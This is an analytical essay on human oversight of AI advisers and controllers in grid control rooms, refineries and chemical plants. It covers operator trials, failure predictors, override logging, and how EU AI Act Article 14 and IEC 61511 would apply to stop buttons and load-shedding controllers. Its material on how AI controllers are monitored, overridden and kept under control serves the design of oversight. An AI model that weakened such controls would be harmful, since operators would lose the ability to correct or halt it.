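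Four operators completed every sub-task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, two needed help more often, and nobody failed. The sub-tasks tested whether operators could find their way through the tool, not whether they could choose a good strategy with it.

The very low workload score is not very informative, because it comes from three people who rated the work at the very bottom of the scale while doing a few tasks freely. Viebahn's team had picked two of them for their excellent results in the first half. Nobody measured the same work without the tool or on a busy shift. The trust questionnaire also asked largely about AI decision tools in general. The operators had little familiarity with such tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help in their work.

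Viebahn works for TenneT and also led an earlier paper on the tool. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no situations in which the AI gave poor advice, so it cannot show whether operators would reject a bad strategy. A follow-up could include strategies that look good only because the model wrongly shows a line as in service, and count how many operators choose them.

### Letting operators answer back

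GridOptions sends information to operators but receives none from them. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a version that operators can also instruct. In two sessions at TenneT, operators thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers found that the operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Forecasts become more reliable as an event approaches, but operators have less time to act on them.

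| | Day ahead | Later the same day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| The operator | Compares different weather forecasts and their likely overloads | Fixes part of a plan and asks for a better remainder | Tells the tool which region to search and how long it may take |
| The tool | Tests strategies against several forecasts | Works out a staggered set of plans | Quickly finds options for a single plan |

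If one substation layout appears in most of the good strategies, the operator fixes that layout and has the tool optimise a second substation around it. The operator repeats the process if some overload remains. The tool then keeps checking the plan against new forecasts and alerts the operator when it is no longer good enough.

Operators who narrow a search in this way are in effect clamping the tool, but openly and for a stated purpose. The interface would still need to show which restrictions are still in force. Otherwise, an operator on the next shift could compare options without knowing that a colleague had ruled out the best one.

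Koster and colleagues present designs but have not yet shown that two-way communication leads to better decisions. An operator who has helped to shape a plan may understand it better, but may also be more reluctant to give it up, which could make errors harder to catch.

### Advice that an engineer mostly ignored

ACAT, a prototype AI adviser tested at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, did much worse. It uses a neural network to suggest how to protect a grid from overloads that would follow the loss of a single piece of equipment. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested it in a realistic simulated control room with one participant, a research engineer who had worked for several utilities and knew control-room operation, rather than with a group of grid operators.

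He worked through each scenario with and without ACAT, on different days. On average he was slightly faster without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. He often disregarded its recommendations and generally trusted his own expertise and the written procedures more. His heart rate suggested he was working a little harder early in the trials with ACAT, perhaps because he was checking its advice.

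His reasons were practical. ACAT identified equipment by the numbers in the grid model, but operators use substation names, so he would have had to translate each recommendation before acting on it. Its suggestions also departed from normal operating practice. The researchers concluded that making the tool more transparent might not be enough to build trust, and that its advice may have to improve too. It is doubtful that his behaviour was disuse, because an experienced engineer may have been right to reject advice that conflicted with the procedures.

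To judge whether an operator was right to reject a recommendation, researchers need to score the grid as well as the operator. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes two suitable measures. One adds up how far equipment remains outside its operating limits, and the other adds up how much the operator changed to reach that state. If the operator rejects the advice and leaves the grid with fewer violations after fewer changes than the advice would have, the rejection was justified.

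In Sweden, experience with earlier tools also seems to affect operators' trust in new ones. For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed and surveyed people who work in power-system control rooms. Those in grid operation saw a need for more automation because the system was becoming so complex, but past introductions of new tools had left them unsure that the next ones would work. Meanwhile, the Nordic grid companies are moving from hourly to 15-minute trading periods and automating a reserve market in which staff have mostly activated reserves by telephone. As decisions become more frequent, operators have less time to consider advice on each one, and companies have more reason to let the software act.

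### The European trials

AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about €4 million, runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and covers power grids, railways and air traffic. TenneT and the French grid company RTE are partners. The project aims to support full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and fully automatic control, according to its progress report to September 2025 (CORDIS, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*).

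The researchers have drawn up 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, including workload and trust. They also simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to see how well the AI recovers. The progress report gives no results from trials with operators. In *AINETUS*, a set of slides from February 2026, the project's coordinator, Bessa, describes plans to bring the components together on a computer at RTE that April.

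One component is designed to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. If it works, it could show operators when to check more carefully, which the green ticks in the Chattanooga study did not. But the predictor is also an alarm, and if AI failures are rare, most of its warnings may be false.

Agents built on language models are at an earlier stage. They can plan a series of steps, use other software and change their plan as results come in. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of these agents in power systems and three other fields, and finds that inadequate human oversight is a recurring gap in all four. It also finds that benchmark tests differ from what real operation demands. These tests can measure how well an agent solves a grid problem, but they don't show when an operator would stop it.

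### The refinery pilot at Port Arthur

The most detailed account of AI advice in a working refinery comes from people with a stake in it. At Honeywell's user conference, Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, described a pilot of Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports the talk.

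The pilot covers a delayed coker, which uses heat to break heavy oil into lighter products. Its compressors need a steady supply of high-pressure steam. If the pressure dips too far, the compressors can trip, and operators have little time to decide which less important equipment to take steam from. The pilot tested four kinds of advice.

| Advice | Reported result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
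| Warning of a steam disturbance | Warnings 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before | Operators have acted on at least two alerts |
| Timing of switches between coke drums | 75% accuracy | The refinery dropped it, because switching also depends on conditions outside the model |
| When to clear coke from the heater tubes | About 75% accuracy over a cycle of 28 to 30 days | Klein sees strong potential for scheduling |
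| Guidance on alarms, for more than 300 instrument tags | High value for new operators, according to Klein | In extended evaluation |

A ten-minute warning would help an operator who must decide what to disconnect, and it leaves time to check the steam pressure independently. Control Global does not say how many alerts operators ignored or how many proved false. Two responses would suggest heavy reliance if there were only two alerts, but if there were 40, they would suggest that operators had little use for the tool or that most alerts needed no action. Control Global also reports that accuracy "increased by 85%" without giving the starting value.

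The refinery's experts checked and approved the alarm guidance before operators received it. This should remove many errors, but it also limits the guidance to situations somebody anticipated. Klein expects the guidance to help inexperienced operators most, but they are also the least able to recognise when it does not fit the situation.

It is more reassuring that the refinery openly withdrew the drum-switching model, after finding that it left out important factors, than that the two alerts succeeded. The clamped optimiser that Boder came across had stayed nominally in service.

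### AI controllers that act

Public accounts of AI with direct control of equipment come mainly from the companies that built or sell it. In Google's data centres, for example, an AI system recommended cooling settings from 2016, and operators made the changes. In 2018 the company announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly, partly because operators had found the recommendations too much work to implement.

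According to Google, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system selects the best combination that satisfies its safety limits. It discards low-confidence actions. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against a second set of limits before applying them. Operators can switch from AI control to ordinary rule-based control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

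Engineers also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. This limit works as a clamp, but engineers set it openly and could widen it as they gained experience. Operators who doubt the AI can switch it off and lose little beyond some energy savings, because the rules that take over have cooled the same buildings before.

In early 2022 the control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR went further, letting a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. This kind of controller learns by trial and error in a simulation. Experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand because conventional control could not handle them. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and the companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

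Here, if the controller fails, the operators are the fallback and have to resume work they now seldom do, which is the situation Bainbridge described. How well they take over in the first year, when they still have recent practice, is therefore weak evidence of how well they could take over in the tenth.

Neither Google nor Yokogawa reported in its announcement how often operators took back control. An uptime figure would help, but the number of overrides and the reasons for them would help more. If operators at Google left AI control twice a year because of sensor faults, that would suggest sound supervision. But leaving it every winter because the water was colder than they were used to would mean rejecting one of the ways the AI saved energy.

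### When the EU's oversight rule applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some of these systems, namely those the Act classes as high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments in force since July postponed the duties for the category that includes infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. So in December 2026 no grid company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

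The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. As of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, covering quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep up to date.

The infrastructure category covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not listed as such, though AI built into certain regulated products can be high-risk by another route. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly, requiring the AI to directly protect the infrastructure from events that could injure people or damage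 property. They exclude AI that only informs staff or improves efficiency, as well as any system whose user has not been designated as a critical entity by a member state.

The draft gives two examples for electricity, summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. It classes AI that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor grid stability or shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid, provided that other systems handle the core safety functions.

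On this reading, an AI that cuts the cost of cooling a data centre would fall outside the rule. GridOptions is harder to classify. It warns of overloads that could damage equipment, but it only advises, and the grid's protective relays would still act if operators followed bad advice. Under the guidelines, companies should take such backup systems into account.

High-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply if public authorities use them. Others are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company could avoid the rule for years by leaving an old system alone. If GridOptions counted as high-risk, a redesign that let operators instruct it might bring it within the rule, even though it would give them more control.

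### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot unexpected performance, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

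These powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so an AI that acts faster than anyone can respond is not automatically unlawful. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must normally confirm each identification.

IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, covers protection systems, whether or not they contain AI. It is mainly meant to ensure that these systems act when needed, so it makes it easy for operators to trigger a shutdown and hard for them to prevent one. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and warns strongly against letting language models make safety decisions in plants.

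| | AI Act, for high-risk AI | IEC 61511, for protection systems | Joint guidance of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Overseers can override the AI or halt it | Operators can trigger a shutdown by hand; a bypass needs a time limit | People stay responsible for safety decisions and can step in |
| Competence | The company using the AI must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Everyone responsible for the protection system must be competent for that task | Staff need training and must keep their manual skills |
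| Logging | The AI must record events automatically | Plants must record failures and how often the system has had to act | Companies should monitor the AI's behaviour |
| Fallback | The AI must come to a halt in a safe state | Other measures must make up for protection that is out of action | The plant should be able to keep running safely if the AI fails |

The AI Act and IEC 61511 can conflict when AI performs a protective function. Stopping an AI that optimises a column removes a source of unexpected moves and leaves the ordinary control loops running, but stopping one that protects the column counts as a bypass. A stop button for the protective AI would satisfy the AI Act but breach IEC 61511 unless the bypass had a time limit and some substitute protection. A designer can meet both rules by making the button hand over to conventional protection, so that the column stays protected when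 the AI is off.

### An AI controller that sheds load

A right to override is hard to apply to load shedding because the action is over within seconds. Suppose a grid company installs an AI controller that measures the load on every feeder and chooses which ones to disconnect. Fixed schemes may disconnect feeders whose solar panels are supplying the grid, which the controller could avoid. It would probably be a safety component under the draft guidelines, which count AI that limits physical damage by adjusting how infrastructure works.

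As with conventional relays, an operator has no time to approve each disconnection, and giving the operator a veto instead is not much better. On the grid in the earlier example, where the frequency falls by 0.21 Hz per second, it would drop to 46.9 Hz during a 15-second wait for approval if nothing else responded. Many European generators may disconnect at 47.5 Hz to protect themselves, so the grid could collapse before the operator answered.

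| When | What an operator with a right to override can do |
|---|---|
| Weeks before | Exclude hospitals and other essential feeders, cap the total load the AI may disconnect, ask for tests |
| Earlier in the shift | Switch from the AI to conventional relays if its readings look wrong |
| The first ten seconds | Almost nothing |
| The next few minutes | Order more shedding, or prevent further shedding if the frequency has recovered |
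| Up to several hours later | Reconnect customers in steps, and decide whether the AI should handle the next event |

A stop button could make things worse during those first seconds. Suppose the controller has disconnected 600 MW of customers and is about to disconnect more. If the button freezes the controller, the grid is still 400 MW short and its frequency keeps falling, at 0.08 Hz per second. If the button also reconnects those customers, the frequency falls at the original 0.21 Hz per second again. The safest design would keep them disconnected and let ordinary under-frequency relays handle the remaining shortage. Article 14 requires a safe state but leaves the designer to work out which state that is.

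The right to override matters more when the AI has acted by mistake. Suppose a faulty measurement leads it to disconnect 600 MW of customers from a healthy grid. The operator cannot prevent this, but can see from an independent meter that the frequency was normal beforehand. If power is restored to everyone after ten minutes, customers lose 100 MWh. If the operator has to wait 45 minutes for a manager or the supplier to agree, customers lose 450 MWh. Authority to reverse the action quickly would prevent more than three-quarters of that loss.

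A log entry that an operator pressed "override" would not distinguish these cases. A contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, argues that Article 14 assumes a period in which someone can still intervene. Companies would therefore need to record whether the system's action could still be reversed when the person intervened. For load shedding, the log should include the time of each disconnection, the frequency, what the operator's screen showed and the time of the override. Investigators could then tell whether an override shortened an outage or came too late to have any effect.

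The draft guidelines also tell companies that are deciding whether an AI is a safety component to consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage. Keeping independent relays behind an AI controller is the safer design, but it could give a grid company a reason to argue that the AI is not high-risk and needs no stop button or trained overseer under Article 14. The Commission could prevent this by specifying that a backup does not exempt AI that can itself disconnect customers.

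### How much authority operators should have

There is a good case for giving operators strong authority over such a controller. They may know things that are missing from the AI's data, such as a fire near a line or unrecorded maintenance. A controller trained in simulations may face a situation that none of them included. Operators may also have to undo what a protective device has done, as the crew at Forsmark did. If a company holds operators responsible for the grid but does not let them switch off a controller they doubt, they take the blame for decisions they could not change.

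One argument for limiting operators' authority to override automation is that a correct protective action can look wrong, as emergency cooling did at Three Mile Island. Operators would also get very little practice at judging load shedding, since Britain had gone 11 years without automatic load shedding of this kind before August 2019. They might also leave protection bypassed for years, as the crew of Deepwater Horizon reportedly did. All of this evidence concerns conventional automation, but it applies at least as strongly to AI if operators find a learned controller harder to predict than a relay with a fixed setting.

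The two cases mostly concern different actions, so a company can set different levels of authority for them. Any operator on shift should be able to order more load shedding, or switch from the AI to conventional relays, without asking anyone, because neither action leaves the grid unprotected. Operators should also be able to reconnect customers as soon as independent readings show that the grid can supply them. But disabling both the AI and the relays should need a second person, a stated reason and a time limit after which protection returns, much as IEC 61511 requires for a bypass in a chemical plant.

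This arrangement fails if the relays fail, as they largely did in northern India in 2012. A grid company that relied on an AI controller for ten years could let its relays fall into disrepair without noticing. Switching off the AI would then leave the grid without load shedding, even though the operator had followed the rules. The company would have to test the relays regularly, measure how much load they would disconnect, and show the result next to the AI's off switch.
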